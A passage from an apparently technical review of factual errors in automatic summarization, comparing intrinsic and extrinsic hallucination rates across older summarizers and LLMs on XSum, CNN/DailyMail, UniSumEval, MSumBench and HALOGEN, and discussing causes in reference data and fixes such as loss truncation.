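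The way these systems generate text can make errors more frequent, because they search for a highly probable sentence instead of sampling at random. If 60% of comparable reference summaries name a day, a system that always takes the likelier option will name one every time.

Some additions are much easier to get right than others. Juncker's first name and office are the same in every article about him, so a system can learn them from its training text, but the day on which a museum closes differs each time. A system can also add a familiar name to a summary where it doesn't belong. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) describes an article about Americans who were not evacuated because it was too dangerous. The summariser PEGASUS added the name Ivan Watson, which is not in the article, probably because Watson, a CNN correspondent,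 was named in other training articles about Yemen.

Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, tracked this learning by saving copies of BART and PEGASUS at ten stages of fine-tuning and having each copy summarise the same 800 articles. On XSum, errors gradually became more common as training went on, although the researchers had expected them to become rarer.

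BART's summaries were about as abstractive as the references after only a tenth of the training and then stayed at that level, so more paraphrasing does not explain the increase in errors. BART did continue to learn the details of the references, including unsupported ones. For an article about a suspect package at a politician's office, it soon gave a high probability to "package", which the article supports, and only later to "Party", which it does not. An automatic checker counted the errors, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the trend is consistent with BART learning unsupported details.

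BART's ROUGE-1 score rose from 41.9 to 44.7 over the same period. But as Chen and colleagues point out, a system can also raise its ROUGE score by reproducing unsupported facts from the reference summary.

### What copying can and cannot repair

PTGEN, the only system in the XSum experiment with a copy mechanism, had the lowest rate of extrinsic errors and the highest rate of intrinsic ones. This is to be expected from its design. The network can copy a name from the article instead of generating one from its general vocabulary, which makes invented names less likely. But the mechanism does not check whether the copied name belongs with the verb beside it. If the network copies "Anna Berg" where it should have copied "the city council", the result is an intrinsic error.

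The XSum figures are only modest evidence for this account. PTGEN's rate of extrinsic errors was significantly lower than that of only one other system, TConvS2S, and the four systems did not differ significantly in intrinsic errors. PTGEN's unsupported passages were also longer. Across all three annotators, Maynez and colleagues counted 12,075 words of extrinsic error in its summaries and 9,302 in those of BertS2S, so by this measure pretraining limited extrinsic error more than copying did.

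Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, made a cleaner comparison on 150 articles from CNN/DailyMail, because two of their systems were the same basic network with and without copying. They counted 304 intrinsic and 42 extrinsic errors for the network without copying, but only 14 intrinsic and no extrinsic errors for the one with it.

On CNN/DailyMail, copying removed nearly all intrinsic and extrinsic errors, probably because a system could copy whole sentences. A copied sentence keeps its subject, verb and object in the right relation, and such sentences make acceptable CNN/DailyMail summaries. An XSum summary has to be a new sentence, so the network copies names and phrases and has to generate the connections between them. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 26% of the pointer-generator's summaries on CNN/DailyMail and in more than 96% on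 XSum.

Bottom-Up first selects words that seem worth including, then generates a summary with a pointer-generator network. Its summaries had 68 intrinsic and 4 extrinsic errors, far more than the plain pointer-generator's, perhaps because Bottom-Up joined shorter fragments.

### Why the CNN/DailyMail figures disagree

Goyal and Durrett sorted the errors in 100 summaries that BART generated for XSum articles and found that 60% were extrinsic and 40% intrinsic. They attribute the extrinsic errors largely to the reference summaries, and the intrinsic ones to BART combining information from distant parts of an article.

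Cao and colleagues found a very different split for BART on XSum, with 862 extrinsic entities and only 55 intrinsic ones. But they examined only names, dates and numbers. An intrinsic error often puts the right names in the wrong relation, which a check of individual entities can easily miss.

For CNN/DailyMail, Goyal and Durrett report that only 14% of the generated summaries in an existing dataset contained errors. They sorted a sample of 50 from ten older systems and found that most of the errors were intrinsic, typically caused by shortening or merging sentences. In one case, two boys from Delaware were in hospital after a trip to the US Virgin Islands, but the summary put them in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands".

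The 14% is an error rate per sentence, so it isn't directly comparable with figures for whole summaries. The dataset comes from *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), whose annotators judged each summary sentence separately and left out unreadable ones. If each summary has three sentences and errors occur independently, $1-0.86^3$, or about 36%, of summaries contain an error. This is much closer to the 43% that Pagnoni and colleagues found for whole CNN/DailyMail summaries.

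Tang and colleagues used the merged labels in AggreFact to compare three generations of system: those from before the Transformer, the early Transformers, and a later group consisting of BART, PEGASUS and T5. On XSum, about 70% of the errors were extrinsic in every generation. On CNN/DailyMail the share was about 50%, with a slight fall over time. This second figure is hard to reconcile with the other counts:

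| Errors on CNN/DailyMail | Systems | Extrinsic share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goyal and Durrett | Ten older systems | A minority |
| Huang, Cui and colleagues | Six abstractive systems | 10% (46 of 457) |
| Tang and colleagues | Three generations, merged datasets | About 50% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from AggreFact's conversion rules, which count all of FRANK's entity errors as extrinsic. A large part of the CNN/DailyMail data comes from FRANK, and entity errors are among the most common types there. Huang, Cui and colleagues instead define extrinsic errors more narrowly, counting an addition only if it is false.

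The annotators also differed in strictness. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 27% of BART's summaries on CNN/DailyMail, while Huang, Cui and colleagues found two intrinsic errors and no extrinsic ones in BART's summaries of 150 articles. The extrinsic share on CNN/DailyMail could therefore be anywhere from a tenth to a half. Still, Goyal and Durrett and Tang and colleagues each found a lower extrinsic share on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum, and most of the errors that Maynez and colleagues counted on XSum were also extrinsic.

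The steady 70% on XSum is less reliable than it looks because the labels come from different teams. Maynez and colleagues labelled the summaries from the two older generations, and two other teams labelled those from the newest. One of these two teams recorded a larger share of intrinsic errors for BART than the other did. The share can also stay stable while the number of errors changes greatly. On CNN/DailyMail, Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 74% of the summaries by a basic network without copying, but in only 23% to 27% of those by two pretrained systems.

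Reference divergence is less common in CNN/DailyMail than in XSum, but still substantial. The manual check in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?* (2021) found missing or incomplete information in 55% of the XSum pairs and 18% of the CNN/DailyMail pairs checked. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021), which compared only entities, reports that around 30% of CNN/DailyMail references contain entities that do not appear in the article.

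Systems trained on CNN/DailyMail seem to reproduce less of the unsupported material in their training summaries than one would expect. Goyal and colleagues found that these systems copied more from the article than the reference summaries did, even at the end of training. Many of the training summaries stay close to the article's wording, so copied words keep a higher probability than new ones. Even when an unsupported fact has some probability, it almost never appears in the output, because a more probable copied word is nearly always available.

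### Removing unsupported words from training

XSum and CNN/DailyMail differ in length, style and abstraction as well as in their references, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reference divergence. An experiment that changes only how training handles unsupported material comes closer.

Kang and Hashimoto proposed loss truncation, in which the system first trains normally and then skips the examples with the highest loss. They assumed that a reference which is very hard to predict probably contains facts missing from the source. In Gigaword, headlines with such facts had 1.7 times the average loss of the others, which supports this assumption. Summaries from the resulting system were rated more accurate than those from ordinary training, and as accurate as the human-written headlines.

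Loss truncation works less well when only a few words in a reference are unsupported. A 20-word XSum summary may contain three or four such words, and averaging the loss over the whole summary hides their high losses. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) found that references with unsupported entities had only marginally higher losses than clean ones, so truncation could hardly separate the two.

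Goyal and Durrett therefore worked with single words. They trained a detector on 2,000 of the summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, and ran it over XSum references to find the unsupported words. They then trained BART to maximise

$$\sum_i M_i \log P(w_i \mid D, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

where $D$ is the article and $w_i$ is the $i$-th word of the reference. $M_i$ is 1 if the detector considers the word supported and 0 if it doesn't. In the museum reference, "Monday" would have $M_i=0$. BART would still see the word as context for what follows, but would get no reward for predicting it.

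They compared this with ordinary training and with loss truncation. All three versions began from a BART model already fine-tuned on XSum and trained on 50,000 examples. The detector measured error rates on the test set, and seven people judged each version's summaries of 50 articles:

| | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Unsupported words ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words with errors (detector) | 32.2% | 31.1% | 23.7% |
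| Sentences with errors (detector) | 74.0% | 70.9% | 61.4% |
| Average share of judges who found the summary faithful | 37.4% | 39.1% | 46.5% |

The same detector selected the words to ignore and scored the results, so its scores may overstate the improvement. Human evaluation does not have this problem, and it showed an improvement of nine percentage points.

This is good evidence that unsupported words in the references cause unfaithful summaries, because the architecture and the starting point were the same. But the detector still found errors in more than 60% of sentences. Some of these errors may come from the starting model, which had already been trained on the full references, and some from the detector, which missed about one unsupported word in six and often flagged supported ones. Goyal and Durrett did not publish separate results for intrinsic and extrinsic errors, so it is unclear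 how much of the improvement came from reducing extrinsic errors.

Goyal and colleagues got a similar improvement on XSum without a detector. For the second half of training, they ignored the half of the words with the highest loss. One reference summary reports that the Bristol flanker Jack Lam has signed a new two-year contract until 2018, but the article never gives his first name or the year. The method dropped "Jack", "until" and "2018" from the loss. It kept "year" in "two-year", which is easy to predict after "two". Their checker found fewer errors in the resulting summaries, which were about as abstractive as before. When they instead dropped whole reference summaries with high losses, the error rate did not improve.

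Other researchers removed training examples whose summaries named entities missing from the source. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* reports that systems trained on the filtered data always produced fewer of these unsupported entities. The gain was largest on XSum and on a collection of scientific papers, whose unfiltered versions contained the most unsupported entities. Filtering also leaves an easier dataset, which may explain part of the gain.

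### Replacing an invented name

Chen and colleagues left the training alone and tried to repair the finished summaries. Their program looked for names and numbers in BART's XSum summaries that did not occur in the article. It replaced each with items of the same kind that did occur there, and a second model chose the best version, which could be the original. The program changed 13.3% of the summaries. Two experts then compared 95 of the changed summaries with the originals:

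| | Faithful | Extrinsic error | Intrinsic error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART's original | 23.8% | 71.7% | 1.7% |
| After replacement | 59.5% | 9.2% | 29.1% |

The program more than doubled the share of faithful summaries. But extrinsic errors fell by about 63 percentage points while intrinsic errors rose by 27, so much of the apparent success came from replacing extrinsic errors with intrinsic ones. One original summary correctly gave Helmut Kohl's age at death as 87, a number that was not in the article. The program changed it to 39, a number that was in the article. Chen and colleagues also tried the program on summaries by other systems. One summary, by BertS2S, correctly gave the number of fugitives as three, which could be inferred from the article although the word "three" never appeared in it. The program changed it to "two".

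Replacement often fails because the article doesn't contain the correct detail, as with Kohl's age. BART had learned to write sentences that include the age of the person who died, but this article didn't give it, so any number taken from the article would be wrong. The faithful repair is to delete the phrase, which the program couldn't do.

The size of the shift towards intrinsic errors also depends on how they are defined. Under the contradiction test, some of the new errors would still count as extrinsic, because a misplaced number does not always contradict the article.

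### Human-written summaries compared with GPT-4's

If references teach systems to add facts, a model that does not learn mainly by imitating them might add fewer. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-4 on five tasks, using 50 items for each. They chose documents from after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended, and had annotators count the unfaithful sentences. The numbers of extrinsic errors below follow from the percentages they report:

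| Extrinsic errors out of all errors | Human-written | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single news articles | 8 of 13 | 4 of 8 |
| Groups of news articles | 45 of 62 | 2 of 5 |
| English news summarised in Chinese | 5 of 15 | 6 of 16 |
| Dialogues | 8 of 15 | 2 of 5 |
| Computer code | 41 of 46 | 3 of 9 |
| Total | 107 of 151 | 17 of 43 |

Averaged across the five tasks, extrinsic errors made up 62% of the errors in the human-written summaries and 40% of those in GPT-4's. GPT-4's summaries had 84% fewer extrinsic errors than the human-written ones, but only 41% fewer intrinsic errors. Most of the gap comes from the tasks of summarising computer code and groups of news articles. People who describe code often know its purpose even when the code doesn't show it, so many of their "errors" may be true.

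The labels are also rough. The Chinese references were translations of the English references for single news articles, corrected by a linguistics student. Yet the annotators found eight extrinsic and five intrinsic errors in the English versions, and five extrinsic and ten intrinsic errors in the Chinese. Translation can introduce misreadings, but it should rarely remove unsupported facts, as the drop in extrinsic errors would imply.

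GPT-4, a 2023 model, differs from the older systems in size and pretraining as well as in how it learned to summarise, so Pu and colleagues' comparison can't show that it was more faithful because it wasn't trained to match such reference summaries. The comparison does show that unsupported additions in human-written summaries also occur outside XSum. Those summaries contained over six times as many extrinsic errors as GPT-4's, and a system trained to match them would have had those errors to imitate.

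## One benchmark across the three families

In UniSumEval, Lee and colleagues had one pool of annotators label summaries by older systems, open LLMs and proprietary LLMs under the same rules. The proprietary LLMs made the fewest errors, and their lead was largest for intrinsic errors. The ranking of the three families looks fairly reliable, but the sizes of the gaps are much less certain, mainly because the annotators saw verdicts from Claude 2.1, one of the nine systems being evaluated.

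### Texts, summaries and annotators

Lee and colleagues took texts from nine datasets, each from a different domain. The last column of the table gives the annotators' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) on whether a summary sentence was faithful.

| Dataset | Content | Average words | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiHow | Lifestyle advice | 66 | 0.78 |
| CNN/DailyMail | News | 674 | 0.63 |
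| DialogSum | Everyday conversations | 154 | 0.78 |
| MultiWOZ | Booking conversations | 252 | 0.66 |
| GovReport | Government reports | 6,264 | 0.49 |
| PubMed | Medical papers | 3,220 | 0.42 |
| SQuALITY | Science fiction | 6,085 | 0.48 |
| MediaSum | Interviews | 1,635 | 0.43 |
| MeetingBank | Meetings | 978 | 0.65 |

The first four datasets count as short and the other five as long. Agreement was generally lower on the long texts.

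The team drew 200 texts at random from each dataset and had all nine systems summarise them. Claude 2.1 then checked every summary sentence against its source text. The team kept the texts for which Claude found an error in at least one of the nine summaries, and drew 25 of these per dataset. This produced 225 texts, 2,025 summaries and 8,133 summary sentences.

Three crowdworkers judged each sentence, deciding whether it contained an error and, if so, choosing one or more of the scheme's four labels. Rereading 6,000 words for every sentence would be impractical, so the screen highlighted the 30% of source sentences most similar to the one under review. It also showed Claude's verdict, with a one-sentence reason.

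### Scores by model

A summary's faithfulness score is the percentage of its sentences that contain no error. The table gives each system's average score for four kinds of source.

| | Short text | Long text | Short dialogue | Long dialogue | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Older systems** | | | | | |
| BART-large | 87.6 | 89.5 | 81.5 | 77.9 | 84.1 |
| Flan-T5-large | 90.4 | 83.3 | 72.3 | 75.4 | 80.4 |
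| **Open LLMs** | | | | | |
| Phi-2 | 72.3 | 84.5 | 86.8 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 96.3 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 91.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 95.9 | 96.9 | 94.7 | 92.9 | 95.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 97.7 | 97.0 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 96.6 |
| **Proprietary LLMs** | | | | | |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 95.5 | 97.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 97.3 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 92.6 | 96.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 96.3 | 99.3 | 98.4 | 95.5 | 97.4 |

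The family averages are 82 for older systems, 91 for open LLMs and 97 for proprietary ones, but the open LLMs' scores span 15 points. Phi-2 scored about the same as Flan-T5, while Mixtral scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5-turbo and slightly lower than GPT-4-turbo. Mixtral's lead over GPT-3.5-turbo is 0.4 points, or about four sentences in a thousand, so the two are effectively tied. Without Phi-2, the open average rises to 94.5.

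Whether a model's weights are open therefore explains little here. Judging by the version names Lee and colleagues list, Phi-2 is the only one of the seven LLMs that isn't a chat or instruction-tuned model, which may be why it did so badly. Size doesn't explain the ranking of the open models either, because Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, beat Llama 2, with 13 billion.

A faithful summary can also leave out many of the text's key facts. The annotators checked how many of these facts each summary included. Claude 2.1, the most faithful system, covered 50% of them on average, and GPT-4-turbo covered 66%. Phi-2 had a perfect faithfulness score on government reports but covered only about a fifth of their key facts.

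The older systems had a disadvantage that the LLMs did not. Lee and colleagues used versions of BART and Flan-T5 fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail for non-dialogue text, and versions fine-tuned on SAMSum, a collection of chats, for dialogue. These systems therefore summarised medical papers after training on news, and council meetings after training on chats. Flan-T5's worst result was 61.4, on meetings.

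This mismatch can't explain the whole gap, because the older systems also scored lower on text similar to their training data. On news, BART scored 91.5 and Flan-T5 84.7, against an average of 97.2 for the proprietary LLMs. On everyday conversations, probably the closest match to SAMSum, they scored 80.3 and 66.0, against 98.2. Each score comes from only 25 texts. Still, BART's 91.5 on news is close to Llama 2's 92.7, so a system fine-tuned for a task could perform about as well as a weaker LLM of the time.

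### Why choosing difficult texts matters less than it seems

UniSumEval leaves out every text that all nine systems summarised without an error that Claude noticed. This looks as if it could distort the comparison, but the effect on the *ratios* between systems is small. Let $F_i$ mean that Claude found an error in system $i$'s summary of a text, and let $S$ mean that the text entered the pool. One error by any system is enough to put a text in the pool, so $F_i$ never occurs without $S$, and

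$$P(F_i \mid S) = \frac{P(F_i)}{P(S)}$$

The denominator, $P(S)$, is the same for every system within a dataset. Of the 1,800 texts, 1,199 entered the pool, so $P(S)$ is about two thirds overall, and selection multiplies each system's failure rate by about 1.5. A system that fails four times as often as another on random texts will also fail four times as often on the selected texts.

This holds only for errors that Claude noticed. An error that Claude missed did not make a text more likely to be selected, so the selection raises the rate of such errors by a factor of at most 1.5. The annotators' corrections show that Claude missed relatively more errors in the proprietary LLMs' summaries, so the selection may slightly exaggerate those models' lead. On randomly chosen texts, every family's error rate would probably be up to a third lower.

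### Error rates by family

Lee and colleagues do not publish an overall error rate for each family, but they do report how often annotators corrected Claude. Their totals add up to 24,399, which is three judgements for each of the 8,133 sentences. Taking Claude's flags, subtracting those that annotators rejected and adding the errors that annotators found for themselves gives these rates:

| | Older systems | Open LLMs | Proprietary LLMs |
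| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgements | 4,401 | 11,673 | 8,325 |
| Errors according to Claude 2.1 | 942 | 870 | 249 |
| Rejected by annotators | 168 | 174 | 56 |
| Added by annotators | 62 | 287 | 229 |
| Errors after correction | 836 | 983 | 422 |
| Error rate | 19.0% | 8.4% | 5.1% |

The older systems' error rate is nearly four times that of the proprietary LLMs. The proprietary rate of 5.1% is higher than the roughly 3% their faithfulness scores imply, probably because the scores combine the three annotators' answers and so exclude errors that only one of them noticed. The other two families show no such gap, which suggests that annotators disagreed more over the proprietary LLMs' errors.

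The corrections also changed how the three families compared. Based on Claude's verdicts alone, the older systems' error rate was seven times the proprietary rate (21.4% against 3.0%). But Claude had missed 7% of the errors that annotators marked in summaries from older systems, 29% in those from open LLMs and 54% in those from proprietary LLMs. Lee and colleagues suggest that errors in LLM summaries are subtler and so harder to detect.

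### Annotators who saw a competitor's verdicts

If annotators tended to trust Claude, they would have missed some of the errors it missed, mostly in the summaries of proprietary LLMs. If they found only half of the errors Claude missed, the true rates would be 20.4% for older systems, 10.9% for open LLMs and 7.8% for proprietary ones. The order would stay the same, but the older systems' rate would be only 2.6 times the proprietary rate.

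The verdicts appear to have influenced annotators. In a trial by Lee and colleagues, annotators who saw only the highlighted source sentences had an agreement score of 0.28. Adding Claude's verdicts raised it to 0.55, and adding its reasons raised it to 0.63. Agreement could have risen because the advice was good or because the three annotators followed it without much thought.

A fifth of the tasks were attention checks, which paired a random, plainly false summary sentence with a correct or incorrect machine verdict. Workers who failed had their answers rejected. Annotators also overruled 19% of Claude's flags and 2.6% of its approvals, so they weren't simply accepting every verdict. But a random false sentence is easy to spot, so passing the check is weak evidence that someone would overrule Claude on a subtle misreading in a medical paper.

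Lee and colleagues also tested whether Claude had biased the choice of texts. They had another model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, check the 1,199 texts in the pool, and it also judged that at least one system had failed on 1,180 of them (98.4%). Annotators found real errors for 93.3% of the 225 texts used in the benchmark. These results make it unlikely that many texts were chosen because of false alarms by Claude. They don't test the verdicts on individual sentences, since two judges can agree that one of nine summaries contains an error but disagree about which one. Llama 3 also didn't check the 601 texts outside the pool, so its check couldn't reveal errors that Claude had missed there.

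Much the same group later looked for a better method. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) introduced a successor, MSumBench, and warned that annotators who inspect an LLM's labels may endorse them blindly. Its annotators instead read arguments for and against each sentence, written by two copies of Llama 3.1, and a third copy's review of the arguments. When two specialists checked both benchmarks, they put the balanced accuracy of the annotators' labels at 80% for UniSumEval and 93% for MSumBench. (The team was evaluating its own new method here, so it had an interest in the result.)

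The scores suggest that UniSumEval missed many errors. MSumBench uses six of the same nine datasets, and its description doesn't mention selecting difficult texts. GPT-4-turbo averaged 96.3 for faithfulness on those six datasets in UniSumEval, while GPT-4o, a newer model, scored only 86.1 in English in MSumBench. It's more plausible that MSumBench's annotators noticed more errors because they had read a case against each sentence than that GPT-4o made nearly four times as many errors on texts that were, if anything, easier. The annotators may also have flagged too much, though the specialists' check gives some reason to doubt that.

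Claude 2.1's faithfulness score needs particular caution. The model ranked first, but annotators could see its verdicts on its own summaries, and the MSumBench paper found systematic bias when LLMs assessed summaries they had written. Lee and colleagues report corrections by family, not by model, so the size of any advantage is unknown. Claude's lead over GPT-4-turbo was only 0.6 points, which is too small to rely on in any case.

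### Which types of error each family made

Lee and colleagues report that proprietary LLMs had the lowest rate of intrinsic errors and older systems the highest, at every text length and for both dialogue and non-dialogue texts. Proprietary LLMs made relation errors only when summarising long dialogues. They conclude that the low rate of intrinsic errors probably explains the proprietary LLMs' higher faithfulness scores.

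The paper uses the word "rates" for this result, but the chart's caption describes an "error distribution", so the chart probably shows each error type's share of a family's errors. A low share alone would not explain a high faithfulness score.

Zhong and Litman reanalysed 980 of the 1,125 summaries of long texts, and their figures help to settle the matter. Dividing the error counts derived from their results by the number of systems in each family gives the average number of faulty sentences per system:

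| Faulty sentences per system | Older systems | Open LLMs | Proprietary LLMs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Out-of-article error | 41.0 | 22.0 | 14.0 |
| Sentence error | 30.0 | 8.8 | 2.7 |
| Entity error | 15.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Relation error | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| All intrinsic errors | 49.0 | 17.0 | 4.7 |
| Extrinsic share of all errors | 46% | 56% | 75% |

If the missing summaries are spread evenly across the systems, a proprietary LLM made about 90% fewer intrinsic errors and 66% fewer extrinsic errors than an older system. Intrinsic errors were therefore rarer in absolute terms, as well as a smaller share of all errors. Their decline accounts for about three fifths of the total difference between the two families, and the decline in extrinsic errors accounts for the rest. The split is the same between open and proprietary LLMs. Lee and colleagues' explanation is therefore right for the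 larger part of the gap but doesn't cover the rest.

Proprietary LLMs added only about a third as much unsupported information to their summaries as the older systems did. Extrinsic errors still made up most of their errors, a higher share than in the older systems, because intrinsic errors had nearly disappeared.

The extrinsic figure for proprietary LLMs is probably the least reliable in the table. Later LLM judges missed nearly all the extrinsic errors in these summaries, and if Claude 2.1 had the same weakness, annotators who relied on it would have missed many too. The real fall in extrinsic errors could then be much smaller than 66%.

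Relation errors were rare in every family, so the result for them is less impressive than it sounds. Annotators used the label for only 27 of the 5,299 sentences that Zhong and Litman examined, and older systems averaged just four each. A few dozen summaries can easily contain none. Sentence errors accounted for most of the fall in intrinsic errors, though they may include some misused verbs and prepositions because the boundary between the two labels is vague.

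That boundary may also explain why the mix of intrinsic errors differs so much in later work. More than half of the intrinsic errors on UniSumEval's long texts were sentence errors. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* applies the same labels to later models' summaries of books. There, sentence errors made up 1% of the intrinsic errors and relation errors made up 54%. Newer models may contradict their sources less openly, but a different reading of the labels could produce the same change.

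### Hiding names and numbers

Companies often remove personal details from call transcripts or legal documents before processing them. Lee and colleagues tested how this affects summaries, using the 25 booking conversations. In one, a traveller asks about the Carolina Bed and Breakfast and then books a train from Broxbourne to Cambridge. They replaced each place, time, day, phone number, code and address with a numbered placeholder such as "PLACE 1", and gave repeated details the same number. Each conversation had about eight placeholders.

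| | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART-large | 82.8 | 79.0 | −3.8 |
| Flan-T5-large | 78.6 | 75.7 | −2.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 97.9 | 95.7 | −2.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 93.9 | 92.6 | −1.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 98.0 | 97.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100.0 | 98.0 | −2.0 |

All six systems became less faithful, and the older ones declined the most. Lee and colleagues found that systems filled the gaps with details that were absent from the conversation or misstated. A summary that invents a hotel name has an extrinsic error, while one that gives the traveller's destination as "PLACE 3" instead of "PLACE 2" has an intrinsic error. The published scores don't separate the two types of error.

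The invented details resemble those from systems trained on XSum, which learned to name a day that the article never mentions. In both cases the sentence needs a detail that the source doesn't supply. But the test had only 25 summaries of about four sentences each, so one more faulty sentence lowers the average by about one point. GPT-3.5-turbo's drop could come from a single sentence, and BART's from about four. The ranking also depends on measuring the change in percentage points. In relative terms, GPT-3.5-turbo's share of faulty sentences grew more, rising by half from 2.0% to 3.0%, while BART's rose by about a fifth, from 17.2% to 21.0%.

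### Rewording without more errors

Earlier research had found that summaries with more new wording tend to contain more errors. Lee and colleagues checked this for each family by correlating abstractiveness with the faithfulness score. They measured abstractiveness by averaging the shares of a summary's single words, three-word runs and five-word runs that did not appear in the source.

The correlation between abstractiveness and faithfulness was −0.24 for older systems and −0.14 for open LLMs, so their more abstractive summaries were somewhat less faithful. For proprietary LLMs it was 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero.

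This fits the idea that a better model can rephrase a source without changing its meaning. Even so, the link between abstractiveness and faithfulness was weak in every family. Based on the squared correlations, abstractiveness accounts for about 6% of the variation in faithfulness among the older systems' summaries and 2% among those of open LLMs. Most of the proprietary LLMs' summaries presumably had no marked errors, so their faithfulness scores would have varied little, which tends to push a correlation towards zero. Missed errors would weaken it further. With 675 proprietary summaries, a correlation as strong as the older systems' −0.24 is unlikely under these labels, but a slight one could have gone undetected.

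### Newer models

The newest of the nine systems is nearly three years old, and the gap between open and proprietary LLMs had narrowed by the time of MSumBench. For English summaries, the proprietary models averaged 87.2 (GPT-4o 86.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro 86.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 89.4) and the open models averaged 86.2 (Llama 3.1 70B 83.5, Gemma 2 27B 87.0, Qwen 2.5 72B 88.0). Two of the three open models beat GPT-4o. On Chinese versions of the same documents, the proprietary models led by about two points.

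Llama 3.1 70B also supplied the arguments that MSumBench's annotators read, so its position was like that of Claude 2.1 in UniSumEval. Despite any advantage this may have given it, it had the lowest English score of the six LLMs.

These models, too, are now well behind the best available. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) evaluates summaries by newer GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi models. In one of its examples, Kimi summarised a research paper that describes LLM families in general as similar in style. Kimi's summary said that GPT and Claude were the most alike, but the research paper names no such pair. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* calls this "unsupported specificity", and in UniSumEval it would most likely be an out-of-article error.

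## The errors that remain in LLM summaries

LLMs from 2023 and 2024 made few unfaithful statements when they summarised news, but researchers who sorted those statements by type got very different results. In one sample of news summaries, 83% of the errors were intrinsic, while on UniSumEval's long texts, more than half of the LLMs' errors were extrinsic. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different mixtures of models and the two teams found and classified errors in different ways.

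### How often LLMs misstate a news article

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, tested 14 LLMs on nine tasks, one of which was to write concise summaries of 1,278 CNN/DailyMail articles. GPT-3.5 broke each summary $y$ into atomic facts and decided whether the article supported each one. The score of a summary is the share of its facts that lack support:

$$f(y)=\frac{\text{unsupported facts in } y}{\text{all facts in } y}$$

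A model's error rate is the average of $f(y)$ over the summaries it wrote. A fact that is true but absent from the article counts as unsupported.

GPT-3.5 and the open Llama-3 70B had the lowest error rates, at 2%, and GPT-4 had 3%. OLMo 7B, an open model whose training data are also public, had 9%. Alpaca 7B, an early open model, had the highest rate, at 70%. Six of the twelve open models were within two percentage points of GPT-3.5.

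The order of the top models means very little. When Ravichander and colleagues checked 100 of the judge's verdicts on summaries by hand, they agreed with 91. Wrongly flagging just 2% of supported facts would be enough to produce a score as high as GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 was also judging its own summaries. Problems like these could account for a gap between 2% and 3%, though not one between 3% and 70%.

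Human annotators found a much wider gap between proprietary and open models. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had six LLMs summarise 943 news articles, two-thirds from CNN/DailyMail and the rest more recent. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields marked the unsupported spans in each summary, and a third review followed if their markings differed considerably. This table compares the *RAGTruth* results with two other measures of similar models. The middle column is 100 minus each model's average UniSumEval faithfulness score.

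| | Unsupported facts (Ravichander and colleagues) | Unfaithful sentences (UniSumEval) | Summaries with an error (Niu and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4 | 3% | 3.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-2 70B | 3% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 3% | 8.2% | 31.3% |
| Llama-2 7B | 4% | Not tested | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 6% | 4.9% | 65.4% |

Some of the differences between columns come from their different units. Across all six models, about 30% of Niu and colleagues' summaries contain an error. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* reports that only about 3% of the characters in these summaries are in a marked span, so most of the faulty summaries are largely correct.

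The difference between counting errors per sentence and per summary can't explain Mistral's results, though. If a summary has five sentences and each has a 4.9% chance of being unfaithful, about 22% of summaries should contain an error, not 65%. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 gives 18%, about three times the rate that Niu and colleagues observed. The studies used different texts and prompts, and may have used different releases of Mistral. UniSumEval's annotators also saw another model's verdicts, which may have led them to overlook errors.

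Llama 2 7B made errors in twice as many summaries as Llama 2 70B, even though Niu and colleagues ran the larger model in a compressed form. They also found more errors in summaries of longer articles, with an average of 0.29 per summary for the shortest third of articles and 0.44 for the longest third. Errors were more common towards the end of a summary.

### Where the 83% comes from

Ravichander and colleagues studied which errors capable models make, using summaries from models with a utility score of at least 0.85. Utility is roughly the share of supported facts, with a refusal counting as zero. Ten of the 14 models qualified, two of them proprietary and eight open. They then examined 100 statements that the judge had flagged, leaving out cases where support was ambiguous or GPT-3.5 had split the summary badly.

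Of the 100 statements, 83 were intrinsic errors and 17 were extrinsic. Under the FRANK typology, wrong entities and wrong predicates were common among the intrinsic errors. Grammatical errors were rare, whereas the oldest systems produced some sentences too garbled to classify.

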